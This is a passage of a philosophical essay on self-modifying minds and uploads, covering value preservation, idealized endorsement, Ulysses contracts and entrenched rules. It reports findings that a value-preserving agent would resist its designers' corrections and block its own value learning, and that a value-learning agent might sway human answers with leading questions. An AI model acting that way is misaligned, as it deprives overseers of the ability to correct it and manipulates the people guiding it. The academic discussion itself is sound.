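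The agent could still edit itself, for instance by rewriting its code to run faster, as long as it went on behaving equally well. Bill Hibbard had proved a similar result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), but he assumed that an agent modifies itself only when it expects a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues dropped this assumption. Their realistic agent never chooses a harmful edit, even if it breaks ties at random, because such an edit is never tied for best.

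### How far the result applies to people

The theorem is about an idealised agent that starts out choosing perfectly by its own standard and knows how every edit would change its behaviour. An upload wouldn't know that much about its own brain, and the difficulty gets worse if it wants to become more intelligent, because it then has to predict what a more intelligent mind will do. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes how an agent that builds a cleverer successor has all the power in one sense, because it decides what to build, but none in another, because the successor will be so much cleverer.

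The model also assumes that an agent's values are about its actions in the world and what it observes, and never depend on the edits it makes to itself. This leaves out much of what Frankfurt thought was special about persons. In the model, an agent that wants to win at chess can't also want to be the sort of agent that wants this. Ines, by contrast, hates her craving and would want to be rid of it even if it never affected what she did. A mind with such second-order desires may have good reason to edit itself, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will stay as it is.

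The model also assumes that what an agent observes next doesn't depend on whether it has edited itself. This excludes the Gandhi case, in which he gets a million dollars for taking a pill. The model doesn't cover changes that others make to the agent, or an agent that leaves its own values alone but tampers with the chess program so that the program always reports a win.

Even so, the realistic agent shows what the original Gandhi was missing. "Gandhi approves of becoming 95%-Gandhi" can mean that he approves of staying 95%-Gandhi for good, or that he approves of letting 95%-Gandhi decide about the next pill. He was asked to consider the second but considered only the first. If he had predicted the whole chain and judged it by his present values, he would have refused the first pill or built a fence before taking it. Nadia could do the same by imagining the 50th cut before approving the first.

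So a chain of fully described edits is dangerous mainly to a mind that treats each edit as if it were the last. Desire surfing is harder to prevent, because a mind can't look ahead to a desire it doesn't know it will acquire. Comparing each new version with the original helps here because Nadia only has to measure how much she has already changed, not forecast what she will become. But by the time she measures it, one bad edit may already have harmed her.

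A mind that preserves its values also preserves any mistakes in them. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent given the wrong goals would resist its designers' attempts to correct those goals. If the designers meant its goals to change as it learned more about what they wanted, it would try to stop that learning. It might also lose interest in exploring, since trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers its expected score.

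The realistic agent keeps its values but still learns new facts and changes its behaviour in response. If someone looks down on a group of people only because he believes something false about them, he could learn the truth and start treating them fairly without changing any of his basic values. But if he wants them to suffer for its own sake, no fact about them is likely to change his mind.

### The consistent sadist

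Values are self-approving if a mind that uses them to judge every available edit would choose to stay as it is. Formally, u is self-approving if E(u, v) is false for every available v other than u. A chain of approved edits stops when it reaches self-approving values. Such values need not be right, though Hume's test, in which the moral sense approves of its own origins, can give the impression that they are.

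A consistent sadist passes the check of reflective endorsement as easily as a saint. Suppose he wants only for other people to suffer as much as possible, and has no reservations about his cruelty. He would refuse an edit that made him kinder, because he would then hurt fewer people, which is a loss by his present values. He would also refuse an edit that made him indifferent to suffering, or one that gave him a hobby to distract him.

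The theorem about realistic agents makes this more exact, because it allows any utility function with scores between 0 and 1. If one such function, u, rewards an agent for other people's happiness, then 1 − u is another, and it rewards the agent for exactly what u penalises. The theorem applies to both, with the same proof. A test based only on whether a mind would keep its values therefore can't tell the two apart. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that keeping an agent from changing its goals does little good if those goals were bad from the start.

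Real sadists are seldom this consistent. A sadist might also want to be loved, or feel sick after being cruel, and those attitudes would give him some reason to change. But this inner conflict would also make him fail the test, and a mind that can edit itself can remove the conflict. Chuck got rid of his reservations about cruelty even without editing himself. They had given him some reason to become kinder, and once they were gone, he approved of his own values.

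Whether values approve of themselves also depends on which edits are available and what comes with them. Gandhi's pacifism gives him reason to refuse the pill until somebody offers a million dollars with it. Even the sadist might agree to become kind if a more powerful sadist promised to torture a thousand extra people in return. So when a chain stops, we may learn more about the edits offered than about the mind. If the only edits available reduced Nadia's concern for others, every chain she could follow would end with less of it.

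Good people can fail the test, too. Suppose Nadia reads about a famine and is ashamed of how little it affects her. She wants to care more about people she will never meet, and she would approve an edit to her values that made her do so. Her present values therefore aren't self-approving, while those of a man who has never felt such shame might be.

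## What a mind would endorse under better conditions

Nadia's shame about the famine came at the end of a night shift, after she read one article. She would approve an edit that made her care more about distant strangers, but she hasn't slept and knows very little about famines. With more knowledge and a night's rest, she might approve a different edit, or none. So perhaps the endorsement check should be based on what she would approve if she were better informed, calmer and more coherent, rather than on what she approves now.

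The ordinary check lets a mind change its values from u to v if E(u, v) is true. The revised check instead requires E(u*, v), where u* is what u would become under better conditions. It would have stopped Suber's machine from botching its migraine cure, and Gandhi from taking the first pill without seeing where the pills would lead.

### Idealizing subjectivism

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the theory behind this revision idealizing subjectivism. On this theory, something is intrinsically valuable relative to a person if and only if, *and because*, that person would have certain attitudes towards it after some procedure of idealization. The attitudes could be desires, judgements or commitments. The procedure could supply missing facts, a more vivid imagination or time to argue things through. The words "and because" mean that the attitude of Nadia's improved self makes the thing valuable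 for her, whereas on a different theory her improved self would merely be better at spotting a value that was already there.

The theory appeals to people who doubt that facts about value exist independently of us, but who still think we can be wrong about what to value. Carlsmith gives several examples. Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but doesn't know that it is an unconscious robot. Betty is passionate about a cause only because she wants to impress a friend, and would drop it if she realised this. Denny is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano, but would give the money to a malaria charity if he vividly imagined the lives it would save. Most of us would trust the versions of these people who had realised or imagined these things over the actual ones.

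However, only Alfred has made a plain factual mistake about how to get what he wants. Denny already knows what his money could do. If we say that Denny judges better when he imagines things vividly, we are taking a side in a conflict within him.

Philosophers have proposed versions of this theory since the nineteenth century. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, by Luke Muehlhauser and the pseudonymous crazy88, explains why many versions are based on what the improved self would *advise*. Someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but her fully informed self would not want to, because she would already know. Similarly, E(u*, v) has to mean that the improved Nadia wants the actual, tired Nadia to make the edit, not that she would want it for herself.

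None of this solves the problem of the consistent sadist. Carlsmith accepts that a being could be fully informed and perfectly coherent and still want as much suffering as possible. Under idealizing subjectivism, that being's values would not be mistaken.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known version is the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which proposed that a very powerful AI should start by working out what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. The AI would act where these wishes agree.

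Yudkowsky's simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. In an obvious sense, Fred wants box B. In a harder example, Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, but says it is because Steve hurts people. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his own. With less hatred, he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky didn't count the killing as part of what Fred really wants. Yudkowsky suspected that if people routinely modified themselves, we would come to see predictable regret after an edit as much like Fred's regret at opening the wrong box.

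Yudkowsky named three things that can make an extrapolation of someone's wishes less trustworthy. "Spread" is how unpredictable the result is, "muddle" is how much the wishes contradict one another, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person now. He thought spread and distance should weaken a "yes" much faster than a "no". For example, if our remote future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp, we needn't fill our lives with it, but we probably shouldn't let anyone destroy the cheesecakes we have.

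He was writing about humanity as a whole, but the rule also makes sense for one mind. If nearly every improved Nadia is appalled by an edit, the actual Nadia should hold off even if she doesn't see why. She has much less reason to make an edit she can't understand just because they urge her to. The rule favours staying as one is, which is a drawback for someone whose present values are bad.

### Which improved self?

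The chess program that Everitt and colleagues imagined has its values written down in one place, its utility function, so we could make the program cleverer and check that the function hadn't changed. Carlsmith points out that people's values aren't written down like this. People have a mix of desires, habits and intuitions, which idealization is supposed to turn into a settled set of values. We therefore can't choose an idealization procedure by checking that it preserves Nadia's values, because her values are whatever the procedure produces. Nor can we check that it leads to the truth about value, because according to the theory there is no separate truth to find.

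Even someone who has learned everything the world could teach them may not be a reliable judge of which values to adopt, because what they learned could have changed their values. Suppose a novel free of falsehoods and bad arguments turns altruists into egoists, and Nadia learns that it would convert her too. A fully informed Nadia has presumably read it and would say that it opened her eyes, while the present Nadia might call it brainwashing. The order in which she reads things could also affect what she ends up valuing, as it does in ordinary life.

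Nadia could instead use whichever procedure she favours now. But she may be torn about that too, and this solution makes her present opinion of procedures the one thing she can't be wrong about. It also gives that opinion authority over everything else she cares about, which raises Watson's question of why a higher-order attitude should override the others.

A person choosing a procedure for improving her values could ask which one her improved self would favour. But different procedures could produce different selves, so she would first have to know which self to ask. Many terrible procedures would produce a self that approved of them. One that turned her into a maker of paperclips could easily leave her grateful for the change, much as a sadist can approve of his own values.

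Any choice of procedure therefore involves a value judgement. An advisor with extra empathy will give Nadia different advice from one with extra detachment, and no fact about the world determines which she should consult. Adding more checks doesn't settle the matter either, because even if ten copies of her thought about each step for a thousand years, she could still wonder what a hundred copies would have said.

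The improved self may also be so different from the original that the original can't tell whether to trust it. Carlsmith thinks that a mind with anything like full information would need a brain far beyond any human's, so he imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with tiny mirrors that bounce light in complicated patterns. Galaxy Joe says the result is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious, and that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether this being sees something precious or has gone badly wrong. We wouldn't ask a galaxy-sized mind that had started out as an ant what ants truly value, and it isn't obvious why humans are different.

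Carlsmith still sees some use for idealization. Different procedures might agree, and even if they don't, hardly any plausible version of him would devote its life to eating bricks. He suggests treating improved selves as advisors whom a person may choose to follow. When a friend worried that his ideal self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the *Harry Potter* books, Carlsmith thought the friend was free to reject that self. This seems right to me, but it leaves the decision to the present Nadia, who needed help making it.

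### Knowledge first or calm first

Suppose Petra cheated Oskar, and he is considering an edit that would permanently delete his anger at her. He is a poor judge of this edit because he is furious with her and doesn't know what she has done since. He can fix both problems by spending a week in the mountains, which always calms him down for a while, and by reading a lawyer's file of statements from eleven other people Petra cheated.

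If he reads the file first, he reads it angry. Each statement reminds him of what happened to him, and he resolves to help these people get their money back. Then he goes to the mountains, reviews the resolution calmly, and still thinks it is good. He also knows that without his anger he would give up after the first dull month of paperwork, so he rejects the edit.

If he goes to the mountains first, he reads the same file calmly. He is sorry for the eleven people and hopes the lawyer succeeds, but doesn't feel it has much to do with him. He thinks about the sleep he has lost over Petra and approves the edit.

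Suppose Oskar starts by giving helping Petra's other victims a weight of 2. Reading the file adds 6 times his anger level as he reads, where 1 is furious and 0.1 is calm. He thinks the anger is worth the lost sleep only if the weight is above 5.

Knowledge first: 2 + 6 × 1 = 8, so he keeps the anger.

Calm first: 2 + 6 × 0.1 = 2.6, so he deletes it.

Both versions of Oskar end up calm and have read every page. They differ because what he felt while learning affected what he came to care about, and the effect remained after the feeling passed.

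Anger often distorts judgement, but calm can too, by making eleven ruined people seem like somebody else's problem, so the calm reading is not necessarily the fair one. Huck, for example, felt light as a feather after deciding to turn Jim in. Watson's test relied on a cool moment, and Carlsmith asks why it should be a cool one rather than a hot one.

Yudkowsky would say that Oskar's wishes have a wide spread. Oskar should probably put off deleting his anger, even though he will keep losing sleep in the meantime, because he can delete it later but may not be able to get it back.

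### Asking the improved selves

As a human, Oskar could only guess what these two versions of himself would say. As an upload, he could make two copies of himself, take each through a different order, and ask them. He would learn that they disagree, which he might never have suspected, and he could hear their reasons.

Muehlhauser and his co-author describe a larger version of this, based on an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It simulates many versions of a person, starting from different times in their life and developing along different paths, then has some of them vote and trade with one another as a parliament. They present this as a way to estimate what someone values, not as a definition of value, so it can tolerate some errors.

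The result of a vote still depends on which copies take part. If seven of Oskar's ten copies read the file first and three went to the mountains first, he will keep his anger by seven votes to three. If he had divided them the other way, he would delete it by the same margin, so the result mainly reflects how he set up the experiment.

The parliament is meant to answer objections from the philosopher David Sobel. He argued that only someone who has lived certain lives can judge them, and that living one life may leave a person unable to judge another fairly. Different members of a parliament can live the different lives, although no member will have lived them all. Sobel also worried that an advisor used to a far better existence might think its ordinary self would be better off dead. Muehlhauser and his co-author concede that their parliament may not solve this problem.

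In a comment on the post, Yudkowsky questioned whether having lived a life makes someone a good judge of it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a great idea, and he doesn't want that to count as a reason for giving it to him. He is surely right about heroin, but parents also say that nobody understands having children until they have them. Oskar would have to distinguish experiences that teach people something from those that only make them addicted.

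Running the copies creates two further problems. The copies are as much people as Oskar is, so he can't simply switch them off when he has heard their answers. And a copy much cleverer than he is might be able to talk him into anything. For advice, Carlsmith likes to imagine a "ghost" of himself that can visit any place or time but isn't much more intelligent than he is. He trusts it more than a much cleverer version because he can understand it.

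### Callard on creating a new self

An improved Oskar develops from concerns Oskar already has. This raises the opposite worry, that the check may block real improvements because his present values give him no reason to want them.

Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, argues that people can't acquire a value by endorsing it. Suppose someone has exactly three values. If she uses all of them to judge the first, she is using that value to judge itself, which biases the result. She can ask whether a person with only the other two should also have the first, but she isn't that person. She can also check whether her values fit together, and may conclude that she ought to care about politics but still not care.

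Perhaps, then, a person should work on herself to acquire new values. Callard adapts a dilemma from the philosopher Galen Strawson, according to which this wouldn't create a new self. If a new value follows from the person's old ones, as when someone who values health learns to value exercise, she has only worked out what she was already committed to. If it doesn't follow from them, it came to her by accident or from outside, and getting it wasn't her own doing.

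Saying that she chose freely between two good options doesn't help. Sartre's young man already cares about his mother when he chooses to stay with her, and we can ask how he came to care. The dilemma then applies to that earlier change.

Callard thinks that people nevertheless acquire new values through their own efforts. For example, some people who fiercely value their independence become wonderful parents. Like the crew of Neurath's ship, who must rebuild it plank by plank without ever leaving it, people can only revise their values starting from the ones they already have, but a series of small changes could still leave them with very different values.

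In her view, the dilemma wrongly assumes that the earlier self sets the standard for the later one. In what she calls aspiration, the later self sets the standard. Someone who wants to learn to love classical music goes to concerts that bore her, takes classes, copies her teacher, and sometimes pretends to enjoy herself. The learner thinks she doesn't yet hear what there is to hear, and she judges herself by the standard of a later self whom she only partly understands. This doesn't require backward causation, because her present desires cause everything she does, but whether those desires succeed depends on the person she is trying to become.

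Callard contrasts this with an investment banker who had wanted to be a clown since his teens and finally left Wall Street for clown school. He needed courage, but he had very little to learn about what he valued.

An aspirant like the music student can't fully approve in advance of what she is trying to become, because she can't see it clearly yet. A strict endorsement check would stop her if she had to approve the whole change at once, but it would let her approve one concert and then the next. These steps resemble the chains of approved edits that led Nadia and Gandhi astray. One difference is that the music student is aiming at the end result and keeps measuring how far she has to go, whereas Nadia never wanted to lose most of her concern for others. But people can also work hard to become something awful, as Chuck did.

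### Whether an instant edit can be aspiration

On Callard's account, an edit that installs a love of music overnight isn't aspiration. She describes aspiration as a kind of learning that takes time, and says that aspirants don't acquire a value the way they might acquire an ulcer or an inheritance. Teachers and parents can help with the work of learning but usually can't do it for someone, whereas the edit leaves the person none of that work to do.

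Edits can still be part of the work. If the student is going deaf, restoring her hearing would help her learn, just as a hearing aid would. An upload that couldn't concentrate for a whole symphony might lengthen its attention span and then go to the concerts. These edits remove an obstacle and leave the student to find out what she thinks of the music. Speed isn't a problem either, as long as the upload actually listens.

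Nadia's proposed edit is different again, because it follows from values she already has. In Callard's terms, she wouldn't be creating a new self, but the edit could still be good.

Even if effort and an instant edit would produce the same love of music, I think the best reason to value the effort is that a learner can stop. Someone who spends a year on classical music, or on a religion, may discover that it isn't what she hoped. An instant edit removes that opportunity because it determines her opinion before she can form one herself.

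### Whether new desires can make someone better off

Besides asking whether a change is a person's own, we can ask whether it is good for them. In *Desire Formation and Human Good*, the philosopher Richard Arneson imagines that he is married to Sam, has close family and friends, and loves philosophy and mountain biking. Someone offers him a pill that will make him stop wanting these things and want only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. The pill is free, works at once, and will give him more of what he wants over his lifetime.

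Suppose that a pill would change a man's desires, leaving them 90% satisfied instead of 70%, and that nothing else matters. If a good life is one in which people get what they want, he should apparently take it. The political philosopher John Rawls objected that such a theory treats people as "bare persons", ready to drop any loyalty whenever another promises more satisfaction.

Dale Dorsey describes a similar case. Faith, an Air Force pilot, has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can take the final tests, or take a pill that would make her prefer to remain a pilot. Dorsey thinks taking the pill would be imprudent. He argues that Faith's future contentment as a pilot can't be a reason to take the pill, because it will be a reason only if she takes it. Heathwood (2024), in *From the Perspective of Prudence, Is It Just as Reasonable to Change*, defends the unpopular view that taking the pill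 would be just as prudent as taking the tests.

Heathwood replies with ordinary cases. Suppose that Faith would come to prefer being a pilot if she thought about it longer. Dorsey's rule implies that thinking longer would be a mistake, which is hard to believe. Or take Steven, who is severely depressed and doesn't care about the weather. Either of two drugs would cure him, but one would make him love cold weather and the other warm weather. He will spend the rest of his life in Fargo, North Dakota. Clearly he should take the drug that will make him love the cold, even though he doesn't yet have that preference.

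Steven's case shows that the desires a choice creates can matter to that choice, but not that they can outweigh the desires they replace, because he isn't giving up anything he cares about. On an intermediate view, creating a desire that will go unsatisfied is bad, but creating a satisfied one is no benefit in itself. This view gives Steven a reason to avoid a longing for warm weather in Fargo, but gives Arneson no reason to swap Sam for television. Philosophers call views that are neutral about creating satisfied preferences "preference-affecting". An awkward consequence of these views is that curing someone's boredom by giving them a new interest does them no good unless it also satisfies a desire they already had.

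Uku Tooming, in *Desire's Own Reasons*, suggests judging a desire by whether fulfilling it would satisfy *the person*, since people often get what they wanted and are disappointed. This test could help Ines, who might notice that drinking rarely makes her as happy as she expects. But it wouldn't protect Arneson, because the pill's makers can ensure that he finds television deeply satisfying.

### Values that are better whatever anyone endorses

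Many readers will think that Arneson's new life is worse because of what is in it. Arneson has defended an objective theory of welfare, on which some things are good for people whether or not they want them. Philosophers still debate the details, and *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* (2026) proposes a revised version. On an objective view, love and understanding might be better than mindless work even for someone who prefers the work. If the same is true of moral values, kindness is better than cruelty even if a cruel person still prefers cruelty after careful thought.

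These views give a mind quite different instructions before an edit.

| View | What to do before an edit | Arneson's pill |
|---|---|---|
| Present endorsement decides | Ask whether you approve now | Refuse if you object |
| Idealized endorsement decides | Ask what several improved selves would advise | Depends on whether they agree |
| New values should come from aspiration | Try to learn what is good about the new life first | Don't let a pill do the learning |
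| Satisfied desires decide, including new ones | Compare how satisfied you would be either way | Take it |
| Only desires you would have anyway can favour an edit | Leave out satisfactions that the edit would create | Refuse |
| Some values are better regardless | Ask whether the new aims are better than the old | Refuse, unless television beats Sam |

The objective view is the only one in the table that directly implies that the consistent sadist should become kind, but it doesn't give him a motive to do so. It also requires everyone else to find out which values are better, which is difficult because they may be mistaken without realizing it, as Huck was.

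An objectivist might therefore still consult improved selves, but as a source of evidence about value. If there is a truth about value, a well-informed and careful mind has some chance of getting closer to it, and agreement among minds with very different starting points would be evidence that they had done so. Agreement among ten copies of Oskar would be much weaker evidence, because they all have the same starting point.

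## Copies, delays and entrenched rules as protection for the endorser

Oskar can ask what he endorses now, or what ten improved copies of him would advise, but both answers depend on the attitudes he starts from. An intruder, or Oskar himself in a rage, could change those attitudes first. He therefore has a reason to protect them before he considers any edit, while he still trusts them. Some ways of doing this require a mind that can copy itself, but others are ordinary, such as sleeping on a decision or giving a friend the car keys.

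### Saved copies and instructions to restore

Before an edit, Oskar could store a complete record of his mind without running it, write down what would count as a failure, and authorise a friend to restore him from the record if the edit fails. Suber calls such an instruction a "living will". He thinks restoring a machine is permissible, and kind, if it agreed beforehand and defined failure clearly enough for the restoration to carry out its own will more than anyone else's.

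This would rescue the machine that botched its migraine cure. It would also rescue a mind that could no longer ask for help, such as a machine instantly paralysed by one misplaced bracket. But the friend can act only on failures that Oskar thought to describe. If someone had already corrupted Oskar's values when he saved the copy, restoring it would bring the corruption back. Copies from several years would help if somebody could tell which was the last good one.

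Oskar would also lose everything since the save. That would be a day's memories if he had lived with the edit for a day, but after five years it would include friendships, and the man who had them might regard the restoration as his death. Restoring only the endorsing attitudes would spare the memories, but there may be no known way to separate the two in an emulated brain.

Restoration is hardest to justify when the edited mind is happy. Suber compares restoring it without its agreement to "deprogramming" a Muslim convert on the grounds that the Methodist he used to be would never have consented to the conversion. The convert does consent to it, and is competent to do so. If the edit had made the mind incompetent, restoring it would be more like sobering up a friend who is about to join the army.

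A prior instruction makes a difference, but Suber doesn't say how much. He calls it "a nice question" whether carrying out the instruction is paternalism, since it goes against what the machine wants now but follows what it wanted earlier. Suppose Ines installs a religious faith for a month, to find out what believers see in it, and tells a friend to restore her on the last day. By then she is devout, harmless and lucid, and she begs him not to. She remembers giving the instruction and would never have had the faith without it, but she also understands exactly what she is about to lose.

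The friend seems to wrong Ines less than the deprogrammer wrongs the convert, though he may still wrong her. Restoring her becomes harder to justify the longer he waits. After ten years she might have a congregation and a husband, and the instruction would come from an earlier self she hardly remembers, much as the elderly Tracy had outgrown the plan she made at twenty-five. An instruction to restore should therefore have its own expiry date.

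### Hal 1.0 and Hal 1.1

Oskar could first try the edit on a running copy of himself and watch how the copy gets on for a few months. This would show him side effects that nobody predicted. It would miss effects that take longer than the trial to appear, and the copy might hide any effects he would dislike. Oskar would also judge the result by his present attitudes, so the trial can't reveal a fault in those attitudes.

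The main problem with copying is that the copy is a person. Suber calls the original machine Hal 1.0 and the modified copy Hal 1.1. Hal 1.0 might destroy the copy because the changes were bad, or destroy itself because the copy is better even by Hal 1.0's standards. It might keep both, or destroy the copy and make the same changes to itself. Somebody dies in three of these four outcomes, and Suber thinks questions about murder and suicide override whatever we conclude about self-modification alone.

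Suppose Hal 1.0 wants to erase Hal 1.1 as a failed experiment, and Hal 1.1 wants to erase Hal 1.0 as an early draft. On Suber's analysis, each could be said to want to paternalise the other, since each wants Hal to be someone the other would rather not be.

The endorsement check can't settle this, because each Hal approves of itself. Prior endorsement normally favours the earlier mind, but these two exist at the same time, and both remember agreeing to the trial. Being the unedited one doesn't obviously give Hal 1.0 the right to delete the other. Hal could have avoided the conflict by setting terms before the copy was made, for instance that both would go on living whatever happened. But a mind that tested twenty edits on those terms would have twenty additional minds to keep running.

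### Edits that expire, and waiting periods

To avoid creating a second person, Oskar could try the edit on himself with a time limit. After two weeks a timer restores his old settings, and he decides only then whether to renew the edit. He would have his old values when he decides, but would also remember living with the new ones. If the edited Oskar could renew it before time ran out, the rule would amount to later endorsement, and an edit that made him cruel and content could last forever.

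A timer would have helped Sally, the novelist who planned to remove a murderer's values at six o'clock and then no longer wanted to, but it wouldn't have protected anyone she attacked before six. Suber notes that harm to others can be permanent even if the edit is temporary, so a machine might experiment only when it has no important work to do or can't hurt anybody. A timer also fails if the edit disables it. And because a timer undoes good edits too, someone who had cured their depression would have to become depressed again before every renewal.

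A waiting period delays the edit itself. Oskar proposes a change, waits, and has to approve it on several separate dates. Roznai (2017), in *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability*, describes a political precedent in the French constitution of 1791, which allowed no amendments for ten years and then required three successive legislatures to approve any amendment.

Waiting stops edits that someone makes in a temper. It doesn't stop an endorser that is already corrupt, because it will be just as corrupt in a month. Nor does it always favour better judgement. Ines's wish to lose her craving was stronger than the craving in only 5% of hours. Suppose that an edit needs her approval at three hours chosen at random, and that she always sides with the stronger desire. The probability that she approves deleting the craving all three times is

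0.05³ = 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000.

The probability that she approves deleting her wish to be rid of it is

0.95³ ≈ 0.86.

Without the rule, she had an 84% chance of losing the craving. With it, the outcome depends on what she wants in her usual state of mind, rather than in her rare clear hours. This helps someone who occasionally flies into a rage, but it is terrible for someone who is only occasionally sober.

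Some changes are also urgent. If Millgram's professor had needed three approvals over several years to drop his policies, he would still have been in Germany when the war began.

### Asking for a second approval

Oskar could require approval from his edited self as well as his earlier one. He would approve a description of the edit, live with the edit for a while, and keep it only if he still approved. This would reveal regret, for example if a calmer life turned out to be duller than he expected. It would reveal little else, because an edit to his endorsing attitudes can make him approve of the edit. Nadia's fifty cuts of 3% would all pass if she was content after each one. The rule is easy to follow, but it lets the edited self undo an improvement just because it finds the change uncomfortable.

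An unedited copy with a veto would protect Nadia better. She could make the copy before her first cut and accept no edit that it rejects. The copy would judge each proposal by the original Nadia's standards, which the later Nadias have no wish to do. But if it sleeps between decisions, it will know less and less about the life it is judging. If it stays awake, its own experiences will gradually change it. It also has all the original Nadia's faults, and it may not want to spend its life supervising someone else's character.

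A trusted outsider needn't share those faults. Suppose Oskar gives his friend Marta the only key that allows anyone to change his endorsing attitudes, along with instructions about when to refuse. If he demands a more vengeful policy at midnight, she can refuse. She may also notice a fault that Oskar and all his copies share. But he might deceive her, or she might have her own ideas about what he should be like. If she loses the key, nobody can correct his endorsing attitudes.

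### Ulysses contracts

Some psychiatric patients already make arrangements like this. In a Ulysses contract, or self-binding directive, a person with a severe mental illness that comes and goes asks doctors to treat them in a future crisis even if they refuse at the time. The contract is named after Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast, which Bratman counts as managing oneself without governing oneself. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that a representative of the treatment team also signs the directive, and that the patient can't revoke it in the circumstances for which they wrote it. Dutch law explicitly provides for such directives.

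Self-binding directives appeal to many of the people who might use them. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed comments from 565 people in an online survey. Of these, 82% endorsed the directives, and most of them said that their thinking becomes distorted when they are unwell. Another 12% rejected the directives, and 40% of them said that their thinking when unwell is valid. Fewer than 6% of the people invited completed the survey, so support among everyone with bipolar disorder could be quite different.

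*Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice* (Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 academic articles and counted the reasons that appeared in them. Thirty-eight articles included the argument that directives promote patients' autonomy, and 26 included the argument that they diminish it. Fifteen raised the problem of giving a past self's wishes priority over the present self's. Eighteen raised the difficulty of assessing mental capacity, a person's ability to make the decision in question. Ten discussed the risk that other people might pressure patients drafting a directive. Only one mentioned that patients would be unable to communicate a change of mind.

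That last problem could be serious for an upload. If Marta has instructions to ignore everything the edited Oskar says, she will also ignore him when he is right. Under Swiss law, according to *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*, doctors need not follow an advance directive if they have reasonable doubts that it reflects the patient's free will or current wishes. But a similar exception would make a directive useless for Sally, because the directive is supposed to override her current wishes.

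One way to reduce the conflict is to let doctors enforce the directive only after finding that the patient has lost the capacity to decide about treatment, as *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* proposes. Sally reasons as well as ever and would pass that assessment, so she would need a contract that binds her while she is competent, which is much harder to defend. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* describes such contracts, which doctors are meant to enforce even though the patient is most likely competent.

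Patients also have experience that an upload may lack. Someone who has had four manic episodes knows what she is like during one. An upload considering its first radical edit can't know from experience what it will be like afterward.

### Whether a protecting rule can protect itself

Suppose Oskar adopts a rule that nobody may edit his endorsing attitudes without Marta's key and three approvals from him. An edit could delete this rule, so he adds a second rule that nobody may edit the first. But nothing protects the second rule, so he can delete it and then delete the first.

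Many constitutions have the same gap, because they declare certain principles unamendable but do not protect the declaration itself. Roznai sets out three responses. The first accepts a two-step repeal, which removes the declaration and then the principle. The second allows a single amendment to remove both, since the result is the same. Roznai prefers the third, which treats the declaration as implicitly unamendable, and says that the two-step repeal may amount to "fraud upon the constitution". Yet in 1989 Portugal amended its list of unamendable principles to drop the collective ownership of the means of production, and nobody asked the court to review the change.

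Oskar could try to close the gap with a rule that forbids edits to the first rule and to itself. Suber, in *Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of the Amendment Clause Itself*, compares such a rule to a prison with two doors. The prisoner would have to open the outer door before the inner one, so he can open neither. By strict logic, nobody could validly begin to repeal the rule.

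Suber argues that law is whatever people accept as law, so even a clause that forbids its own repeal lasts only while people accept it. New Mexico's constitution says that only a special convention may change its section on amendments. In 1970 the state's attorney general advised that an ordinary amendment could repeal this protection, but attempts to do so in 1965, 1970 and 1971 all failed.

A rule that Oskar merely intends to follow has the same weakness, because an edit can change what he accepts. Software can enforce the rule more strictly. If the computer that runs him rejects every edit made without Marta's key, he can't repeal the rule on his own, however much he wants to. Roznai quotes the jurist Vedel's remark that an unamendable provision cannot "be given to a jailer who will guard its intangibility". An upload could give its rule to a jailer, but it would then have to rely on the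 jailer to guard it.

The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross raised a different puzzle, about whether a rule for making changes can authorise a change to itself. Suber, in *Self-Application*, a chapter of *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990), sets it out as a deduction. Applied to Oskar, it goes like this:

1. An edit is valid if and only if Oskar approves it on three separate days.
2. On three separate days, Oskar has approved a new rule, that an edit is valid if and only if he approves it once.
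3. Therefore, the new rule is valid.

The conclusion contradicts the first premise, because an edit that Oskar approves only once is invalid under the old rule and valid under the new one. An argument whose conclusion contradicts its consistent premises can't be valid, so Ross thought that such a rule can't lawfully amend itself. One could object that the two rules are in force at different times, but Suber replies on Ross's behalf that the argument depends on both, because the new rule gets its authority from the old one through this argument.

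If Ross were right, Oskar could never use his check to authorise weakening it, which might suit him. But 47 American states have amended their own amending clauses, and no court has struck down any of these amendments. Suber concludes that the paradox is real but the law tolerates it, and a self-editing mind could presumably do the same.

A better protection is to make the rule as hard to change as the attitudes it protects. Any edit to the rule would then need three approvals and Marta's key. This closes the two-step route, because both steps have the same requirements, and it avoids the prisoner's problem, because it doesn't forbid any change outright.

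Oskar might still want a permanent lock. Whether he can make one depends on a distinction Suber borrows from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, between a "self-embracing" power, which can limit itself forever, and a "continuing" power, which can't. If Oskar's power over himself is self-embracing, he can lock in his values along with any mistakes in them. If it is continuing, he will always be able to undo any lock he makes.

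Roznai gives a reason to be suspicious of entrenched rules. He thinks that an amending power can later remove whatever it creates, and that only a higher authority, the people who founded the constitution, can bind it. Oskar's only founder is his earlier self, so a rule he adopts on Tuesday has no higher authority behind it than his decision to repeal it on Thursday.

### Removing the motive to interfere

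These devices are all meant for an endorser who may try to get around them. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) looks for a way to remove the motive to do so. If an artificial agent learns its values by, for example, asking people questions, its present values give it a reason to influence the answers. It might ask leading questions or wait until somebody is tired, as Oskar could with Marta.

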